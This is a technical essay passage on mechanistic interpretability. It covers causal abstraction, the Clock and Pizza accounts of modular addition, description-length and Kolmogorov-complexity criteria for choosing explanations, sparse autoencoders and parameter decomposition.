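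The restriction to linear mappings excludes the recoding between Geiger and colleagues' two circuits, because B2 = 1 − D1 − D2 + 2 · D1 · D2 contains a product. But in arithmetic modulo 2, the same recoding is the sum 1 + D1 + D2, so whether a mapping counts as linear depends on the arithmetic. Neural networks apply their weights using ordinary arithmetic, so that is the right choice for them. The Fourier transform is linear in ordinary arithmetic, so the restriction permits the changes of basis behind the Clock and the Pizza.

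Requiring a linear mapping may still be too strict. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store each symbol in a sequence as a vector whose direction gives the symbol and whose size gives its position. A linear mapping can't separate the two. In 2025 they knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained language model, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't rule it out.

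The opposite problem is more serious. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed that even rotations can find an algorithm that the network doesn't use. They imagine a language model that chooses between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is singular, and then add a unit that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything.

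Suppose the gender unit is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the model writes "are" whenever its number direction is positive. Both words are singular, so let the number direction be −0.5 for both. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that one new axis points equally along gender and number, and copy the value on that axis from "woman" to "man":

| State | Gender unit | Number direction | Verb |
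|---|---|---|---|
| "man" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| "woman" | +1 | −0.5 | is |
| "man" with the new axis copied from "woman" | 0 | +0.5 | are |

The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, although the gender unit is connected to nothing. The rotated axis reads gender from one direction and writes it into another. *Parasite Features* also reports such links in language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations.

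The argument from weighted sums gives a reason to think that a linearly stored quantity is available to the next layer, but the next layer may not use it. Sutter and Yao's team conclude that success under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description. Another option would be to limit the number of bits needed to state the mapping, but this requires a way to measure simplicity.

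### Asking for predictions about new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements every algorithm that matches it after some translation. They prefer not to restrict the definition of implementation, but they argue that not every match explains the network's behaviour. They think a good explanation should help predict what the network will do in new circumstances.

Their example is a child who has solved the puzzle with shapes and faces and then sees arrows pointing up or down. If she compares each pair and then compares the results, the same method works as soon as she can tell up from down. If she learned the final answer for each combination of shapes and faces, she has no separate comparison to reuse. The two circuits agree on all the original cases but lead us to expect different results with the arrows.

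There is some evidence that this test separates useful mappings from empty ones. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear mappings to locate causal variables in language models. Those variables helped predict whether a model would answer correctly when a familiar question changed in some irrelevant way, such as giving a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Sutter and Minder's team, in contrast, trained a nonlinear mapping on sentences with one set of names and found low interchange accuracy when they tested it on another set. The mapping had worked on unseen sentences with familiar names, so the test's result depends on how much the new inputs differ from the training inputs.

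Requiring a description to predict behavior on new inputs is better justified than requiring linearity. People want explanations partly because they can't observe everything a system will do, and that reason holds however the system stores information. But someone still has to choose the new inputs. A description that predicts the network's answers about lira may fail on questions in French, and nothing in the network determines which failures matter.

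Modular addition is a difficult case for this answer because a network trained modulo 113 has no token for any other number, so there is no equivalent of the arrows. Geiger and colleagues concede that, for one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, it is hard to see what anyone could demand beyond a causal match after translation.

Researchers could still fit a mapping on some swaps and test it on others. With 12,769 input pairs, there are about 163 million ways to choose one run to change and another to copy from. There is no reason to expect a lookup table built from a small sample to get the rest right. Researchers could also test predictions about training, but Nanda and colleagues could track their key frequencies only in hindsight.

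### Accepting several descriptions

A less strict response is to stop trying to single out one description. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter for predicting or controlling a network, though it does matter for understanding one. They point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions.

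The 159 matches in the XOR network are less contradictory on this view. Each correctly predicts the effect of swapping the values of particular units. These predictions can all be true because a network can have several places where a swap changes the answer in the right way. The matches conflict only if a researcher also claims that one of them gives the network's only algorithm, or the only place where it runs.

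This response does not have to justify a restriction on mappings, but it does need a standard for prediction and control. On the swaps that Sutter and Minder's team tested, their nonlinear mappings gave perfect control over untrained language models. Someone who accepts every description that allows control would therefore have to accept that an untrained model identifies who received a gift. They could avoid this by requiring the mapping to work for new names too, but they would then be relying on Geiger and colleagues' answer and would have to choose the new inputs.

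Even if we accept several descriptions, causal tests can still reject others once their variables have fixed places in the network. For example, 7 + 7 and 10 + 4 both equal 2 modulo 12. On the Clock account, the state at frequency 1 depends only on the sum, so copying it from either pair into another run should have the same effect. On the Pizza account, the state copied from 7 + 7 should strongly favour 2, while the state copied from 10 + 4 should favour no answer, because 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the circle.

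Interchange accuracy might not reveal this difference, because it measures only whether the highest-scoring answer is the predicted one, and other frequencies may produce that answer in both cases. To detect the difference, a researcher would have to compare the scores of all candidate answers.

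## Can simplicity choose between descriptions?

When several descriptions fit a network equally well, one could prefer the simplest. The usual way to make this exact is to count bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives the standard formula, which goes back to Jorma Rissanen's work of 1978:

L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D | M)

A two-part code measures a description M of data D by adding two lengths. L(M) is the number of bits needed to state M, and L(D | M) is the number needed to correct its errors so that a reader can recover D exactly. The best description has the smallest total. A vague description takes few bits to state but needs many corrections. Copying out the data removes the need for corrections but saves no bits.

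Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply the formula to explanations of networks. The data are the network's behaviour, and the two terms measure how complex an explanation is and how much it gets wrong. They prefer to set a limit on the errors and look for the shortest explanation that stays within it. They can do this because researchers know a network's weights exactly, whereas experimental measurements contain noise.

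### One hidden unit in bits

If a hidden unit has one input weight for each of the 113 tokens, and we round each weight to one of 256 levels, then each weight takes 8 bits. A plain list of the weights takes 113 × 8 = 904 bits.

If the weights lie on a single wave, describing them takes 22 bits: 6 for the frequency, because there are 56 to choose from, and 8 each for the phase and height.

Real units rarely follow a wave exactly. If each weight can differ from the wave by up to three levels in either direction, there are seven possible corrections per weight. Each correction takes about 2.8 bits, so correcting the whole list takes 317 bits and the total rises to 339. Someone who tolerates errors of up to three levels can omit the corrections and needs only 22 bits.

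The reader also has to know what a wave is. Suppose the definition takes 1,000 bits. For one unit, the wave description would then take 1,022 bits, which is more than the plain list. But the definition is needed only once and it saves 882 bits per unit, so the wave description is shorter overall for two or more units. For 512 units, the waves take 12,264 bits and the plain lists take 462,848.

Relations between weights save more bits. The unit's weights to the 113 answers might form a second wave, which takes another 22 bits to describe. If that wave has the same frequency as the first and twice the phase, we only need to state its height, and the unit takes 30 bits instead of 44. Bit-counting works as hoped here, since finding a real regularity shortens the description.

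A unit that responds to a single token has one nonzero entry in its list, and stating that entry takes 15 bits, 7 for the position and 8 for the value. The unit's Fourier transform contains all 56 nonzero frequencies equally strongly. Stating a height and a phase for each, plus the constant, takes 56 × 16 + 8 = 904 bits.

| | In a language of single entries | In a language of waves |
|---|---|---|
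| Unit that follows one wave | 904 bits | 22 bits |
| Unit that responds to one token | 15 bits | 904 bits |

One could shorten the last entry by noting that all the heights are equal and the token's position determines every phase, but this amounts to adding a name for single entries to the language of waves. The length of a description depends on which structures the language has names for.

### How much freedom the language leaves

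A richer language could have names for both structures and use one extra bit to specify which is meant. The two units would then take 23 and 16 bits to describe. But no language can give everything a short description. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states that at most 2^k predictors can have a description length of k bits or less. The same limit applies to lists of weights. Of the 2^904 possible lists, at most 2^22, or about four million, can have descriptions of 22 bits or fewer.

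In any language fixed in advance, a random list has at most one chance in 2^882 of being that simple. A 22-bit description that fits is therefore overwhelming evidence that the weights have some structure, as long as nobody designed the language after seeing the weights. The Fourier account meets this condition, because mathematicians had used these waves for two centuries before anyone trained a network to add. The argument doesn't show that waves are the only structure in the weights, since another language fixed in advance might describe the weights just as briefly.

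Counting bits also limits what an analyst can gain by relabelling the tokens. Any single list of weights looks tidy if we sort the tokens by weight, but stating an arbitrary order of 113 tokens takes about 612 bits. Nguyen's order for multiplication takes far fewer, because "successive powers of 3" is a short rule. This difference in bits is a reason other than taste to accept Nguyen's order and reject one made up to suit a single unit. An arbitrary order that simplified all 512 units would be worth stating, because it would add only about 1.2 bits per unit.

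### The invariance theorem

To avoid choosing a language by hand, one could allow every computer program as a description. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints them. It still depends on the programming language, but only up to a limit. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for all data x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

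This is the invariance theorem. It holds because a program written in V also runs in U if we put an interpreter in front of it, meaning a program in U that carries out V's instructions. The interpreter has the same length whatever the data are. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) states that Kolmogorov complexity is optimal compared with any other computable measure of description length "up to an additive constant".

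Whatever the constant is, describing the weights as a wave takes fewer bits than listing them once the modulus is large enough. For a modulus of 10,007, a plain list takes 80,056 bits and a wave takes 29.

A particular network has a fixed size, though. Suppose c is 5,000 bits. A change of language could lengthen one description by 5,000 bits and shorten the other by as much, so it could reverse any ranking based on a difference of less than 10,000 bits. A wave saves 882 bits on one unit, so a change of language could reverse the preference for waves over raw weights if we described only that unit. It couldn't reverse the preference for all 512 units, where waves save 450,000 bits.

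The disputed accounts, the Clock and the Pizza, are much closer in length than a description in terms of waves is to a list of raw weights. The Pizza's formula is the Clock's multiplied by the distance factor, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. That factor has 15 characters, or about 120 bits at 8 bits per character, and its length doesn't grow with the modulus. We can't use the invariance theorem to rank accounts this close in length.

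The corrections can settle the choice between the Clock and the Pizza, because nearly all the bits are in this second term of the code, which measures fit. Modulo 59, a network produces 205,379 scores across all pairs and candidate answers. If the extra factor saved a tenth of a bit of correction on each score, it would save about 170 times the 120 bits it adds.

Kolmogorov complexity has two further drawbacks. No program can compute it for all data, and, as *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* notes, it is less clear how to measure the complexity of a neural network's function than the length of a program.

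### Grue and natural properties

Philosophers met the same problem in the theory of induction. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

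Goodman argued that "green" is simpler than "grue" only relative to the words we start with. Defining "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue" requires a date, but so does defining "green" in terms of "grue" and "bleen", its counterpart with the two colours swapped. The two hidden units show the same symmetry, since a single entry is a complicated sum of waves and vice versa.

David Lewis, in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), held that some properties are more natural than others, regardless of the language used to describe them. He argued that the simplicity of theories should be compared in a language whose basic words stand for natural properties. Otherwise one could invent a predicate F that applies to everything exactly when a theory is true, and shorten the theory to "everything is F". The equivalent for a network would be a language with a one-bit name for its complete list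 of weights.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi build this dependence into their definition of conciseness, which is the number of bits an explanation takes relative to a background theory. For a network that adds, two reasons other than bit counts favor waves over single entries for inclusion in that theory: waves suit the group in the task, and gradient descent tends to produce them.

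### The hidden layer as a numerical integral

Yip and colleagues measure simplicity differently, by how much work it takes to check an explanation. They applied this measure to the step the 2023 account left unexplained, in which ReLU units turn waves in a and b into waves in a + b. Their main network is a Pizza network that has 512 hidden units and adds modulo 59.

A unit with frequency k and phase φ receives, up to scale,

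cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)

The first factor is the same for every unit of that frequency, and its sign doesn't affect the result, so we can set it aside. Yip and colleagues found that the phase of the unit's output weights is almost exactly 2φ. The unit therefore adds to the score of candidate c a multiple of

ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ)

If there were a unit for every phase around the circle, the sum over units would become an integral over φ from −π to π, and its value is

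⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the Clock's score, apart from the factor of ⅔. The derivation has four steps:

1. Write θ for w(a+b)/2 + φ. As φ goes once around the circle, so does θ, and the starting point makes no difference.
2. The second factor becomes cos(w(c−a−b) + 2θ), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)) · cos 2θ + sin(w(a+b−c)) · sin 2θ.
3. The part with sin 2θ cancels, because ReLU(cos θ) has the same value at θ and −θ while sin 2θ has opposite signs there.
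4. What remains is cos(w(a+b−c)) times the integral of ReLU(cos θ) · cos 2θ. That integral is ⅔ whatever the inputs are.

The real network has four key frequencies, with an average of 128 units each, so it can only approximate the integral. Yip and colleagues treat each unit as one rectangle under the curve. The unit's phase gives the rectangle's position, the size of its weights gives the width, and the formula above gives the height.

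The integral explains why the hidden layer's output has the form the wave account describes. It also makes the spread of the phases part of the method, because the rectangles estimate the area well only if they cover the circle evenly.

The integral also leads to a limit on the error that holds for every input. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so at a distance d from a unit's phase, the curve differs from the height of the rectangle by at most 2d. Adding up these possible errors gives a limit that doesn't depend on a, b or c. The computation needed to find this limit grows in proportion to the number of weights, whereas running the layer on every pair takes computation proportional to the number of weights times the number of pairs. The table gives the errors as a share of the integral's average size.

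| Frequency | Actual error, from running every input | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

A limit of 1 or more would be useless, since estimating the integral as zero would do as well. These limits are below 1, but they are 11 to 16 times the actual errors. Yip and colleagues say they don't fully understand how the network places its rectangles. For example, a crowded stretch of the circle can partly make up for a sparse one beside it, and they found no way to account for this without much computation.

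The limits also cover only the ½|z| part of ReLU, because the ½z part adds nothing to the integral. For ReLU as a whole, the limit at frequency 12 was 0.55, larger than the integral's average size of 0.42, so the guarantee failed. The account also requires each unit's input and output weights to have the same main frequency, which was true of every unit in 100 of the 151 trained networks.

Describing each unit by one wave also omits a small second wave, at twice the main frequency, that most units contain. If each unit had only one wave, the scores should contain the Pizza's distance factor. But the Clock's formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in the scores and the Pizza's only 86. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to the second wave, which raises the right answer's score for nearly opposite inputs, where the Pizza does poorly. The main wave determines the second wave's frequency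 and phase, so including it adds only the 8 bits for its height. Without it, the description is shorter but wrong about how the network handles its hardest pairs of inputs.

### Simplicity among other virtues

Nobody has formulas like these for larger models, so researchers need more general standards. *Evaluating Explanations* takes a list of virtues from the philosophy of science and argues that explanations with these virtues are more likely to be true. It rates three as most important: simplicity, fruitfulness (success with data that were not available when someone devised the explanation) and being hard to vary.

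An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it increases

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. If we measure both terms in bits, this is the two-part code with its sign reversed, because the cost of corrections is minus the logarithm of that probability. A hard-to-vary explanation is therefore one that no small edit can shorten, once we count the corrections. The virtue sounds independent of simplicity, but it depends on the choice of language in the same way.

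Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities in an explanation, conciseness is its length in bits, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently. The addition table modulo 113 counts as a single entity, and a one-line program can print it, but writing it out entry by entry takes about 87,000 bits. They leave open which measure interpretability should use.

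### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers usually train it to use as few features as possible at a time. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose minimising the description length instead. If L₀ features are active out of a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, the cost is at most about

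L₀ · (B + log₂ D)

In one published autoencoder for the language model GPT-2, 65 of 25,000 features are active on average. Identifying them and giving their strengths at 7 bits each takes 1,405 bits per token, while sending the 768 raw activations would take 5,376. This comparison overstates the autoencoder's advantage, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because the autoencoder captures only 93 per cent of the variance. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature would then be active at a time, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits, not counting the bits needed to describe the enormous dictionary.

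Using few features and using few bits are therefore different aims. Suppose features A and B each occur 10 per cent of the time, independently of each other. A dictionary could contain just A and B, or it could have separate features for "A only", "B only" and "both". The second dictionary has fewer active features on average, 0.19 per input instead of 0.20, as it would for any A and B that sometimes occur together. But if we encode each feature separately, the second dictionary takes 0.954 bits per input and the first takes 0.938. If half of A's occurrences coincided with B, the second would take fewer bits than the first, 0.859 instead of 0.938.

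This result depends on encoding the features separately. A joint code for all the features would give both dictionaries the same length, because they carry the same information. Ayonrinde and colleagues base their choice of language on what people find easy to understand, and they require separate encoding because people can't keep track of every interaction between features.

They also tried the method on pictures of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The autoencoder with the shortest code had features that looked like pen strokes. Those with more active features had features that looked like small fragments of digits, and those with fewer had features that looked like almost whole digits. This is encouraging, but handwriting is an easy case because we already know it consists of strokes.

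In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries approach one correct list of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They compared eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2, and two trained on a larger model.

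Leask and colleagues' first method moves features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of these features improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction, so its dictionary had been incomplete. Others only duplicated what it already contained. Their second method trains another autoencoder on the features themselves. It split a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so features in large dictionaries can be divided further. They conclude that dictionary size is a subjective choice, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

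Description length doesn't always settle that choice the way people would want. In one of their illustrations, every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes. A small dictionary has six features, one for each colour and each shape, and a large one has nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". By the formula above, with 7 bits per strength, an input takes about 19 bits to describe with two active features from the small dictionary and about 10 with one from the large dictionary. The three extra dictionary entries only have to be described once, so with enough inputs the total description is shorter with "blue square" than with "blue" and "square".

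### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into a sum of simple pieces, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Two versions of the method appeared in 2025. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a full language model with 67 million weights. Each piece in its decomposition reads from one direction and writes to another.

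Counting how many pieces each input needs isn't enough to judge a description, as Bushnaq and colleagues show with a hypothetical example. Each training input gets its own made-up piece of weights, which reproduces the network's output on that input and is marked as the only piece needed there. Every input then needs just one piece, but the pieces form a lookup table that has nothing to do with how the network works. To rule this out, Bushnaq and colleagues require that removing the unneeded pieces in any combination leaves the output almost unchanged, and they search for the most damaging combinations during training. The lookup table would fail this requirement because its pieces interfere with one another when only some of them are removed.

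The finished decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. Keeping only those raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. The requirement on removals also held only in part, because removing certain combinations of pieces marked as unneeded could still change the output a great deal. The researchers measured this change by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations and 40.2 after 320 steps.

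The number of pieces this method uses depends less on the size of the dictionary than it does with autoencoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use, by a stricter count, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, which are similar to autoencoders but imitate a layer's computation, the number in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.

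But the pieces themselves vary between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and compared each direction with its closest match in another run, where 1 would mean an identical direction. The average was 0.52 for the directions that pieces read from and 0.48 for those they write to, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way. The researchers think there may be a space of equally good decompositions instead of a single correct one.

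Bushnaq and colleagues also question which description should be short. Autoencoders shorten the description of the activations, and parameter decomposition shortens the description of the weights in use. Researchers want a short description of the computation, but Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no general measure of its length.

The length of a description also depends on its intended reader. One method for grouping pieces that work together adds two description lengths. The first is for a reader who already has the whole dictionary and needs only the labels of the active groups. The second is for a reader who receives a single explanation and needs its pieces in full. The weighting between the two was set by hand and not carefully tuned.

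### Short to state, cheap to check, easy to grasp

"Simple" has had three meanings in this debate. For Rissanen's code, a simple description is one that is short to state. For Yip and colleagues, and for compact proofs in general, it is one that takes little computation to check. In everyday use, it is one that a person can easily understand.

For the network that He and colleagues studied, the training program may be a much shorter exact description of the weights than one that treats the units as waves. The network's 23,552 weights take about 188,000 bits at 8 bits each. Describing all 512 units as waves takes about 15,000 bits, including 1,000 to define a wave, and correcting every weight, at 2.8 bits each as before, brings the total to about 81,000. The training program, together with its random seed, reproduces every weight without corrections and takes 16,000 bits if it has 2,000 characters.

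| Description | Short to state? | Cheap to check? | Easy to grasp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It adds correctly" | Yes | No, one has to run every pair | Yes |
| Training program and random seed | Yes | No, one has to repeat the training | Yes, but it doesn't say how the network adds |
| Waves combined by a numerical integral | Fairly | Yes, but the guarantee is loose | Only with some calculus |
| Complete list of weights | No | Yes, one compares the numbers | No |

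The training program gives the exact weights in the fewest bits, but it doesn't describe how the finished network works. The wave account is the better choice only if we tolerate small errors in the weights or ask for a description of the network's steps, and both are decisions about what an explanation is for.

Gauderis and colleagues distinguish the first and third meanings by dividing the length of an explanation into two parts. One part describes the network's components and how they connect, and its length depends only on the network and the chosen code. The other relates those components to ideas a person already has, and its length varies from person to person. They warn that a concise description is not necessarily easy to interpret.

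They also prove that shortening the first part always improves the whole explanation if the code gives shorter descriptions to the components that people find easier to understand. The proof is sound, but the condition assumes most of what we would want to show, because researchers would already need to know which components people find easy to understand before they could design such a code.
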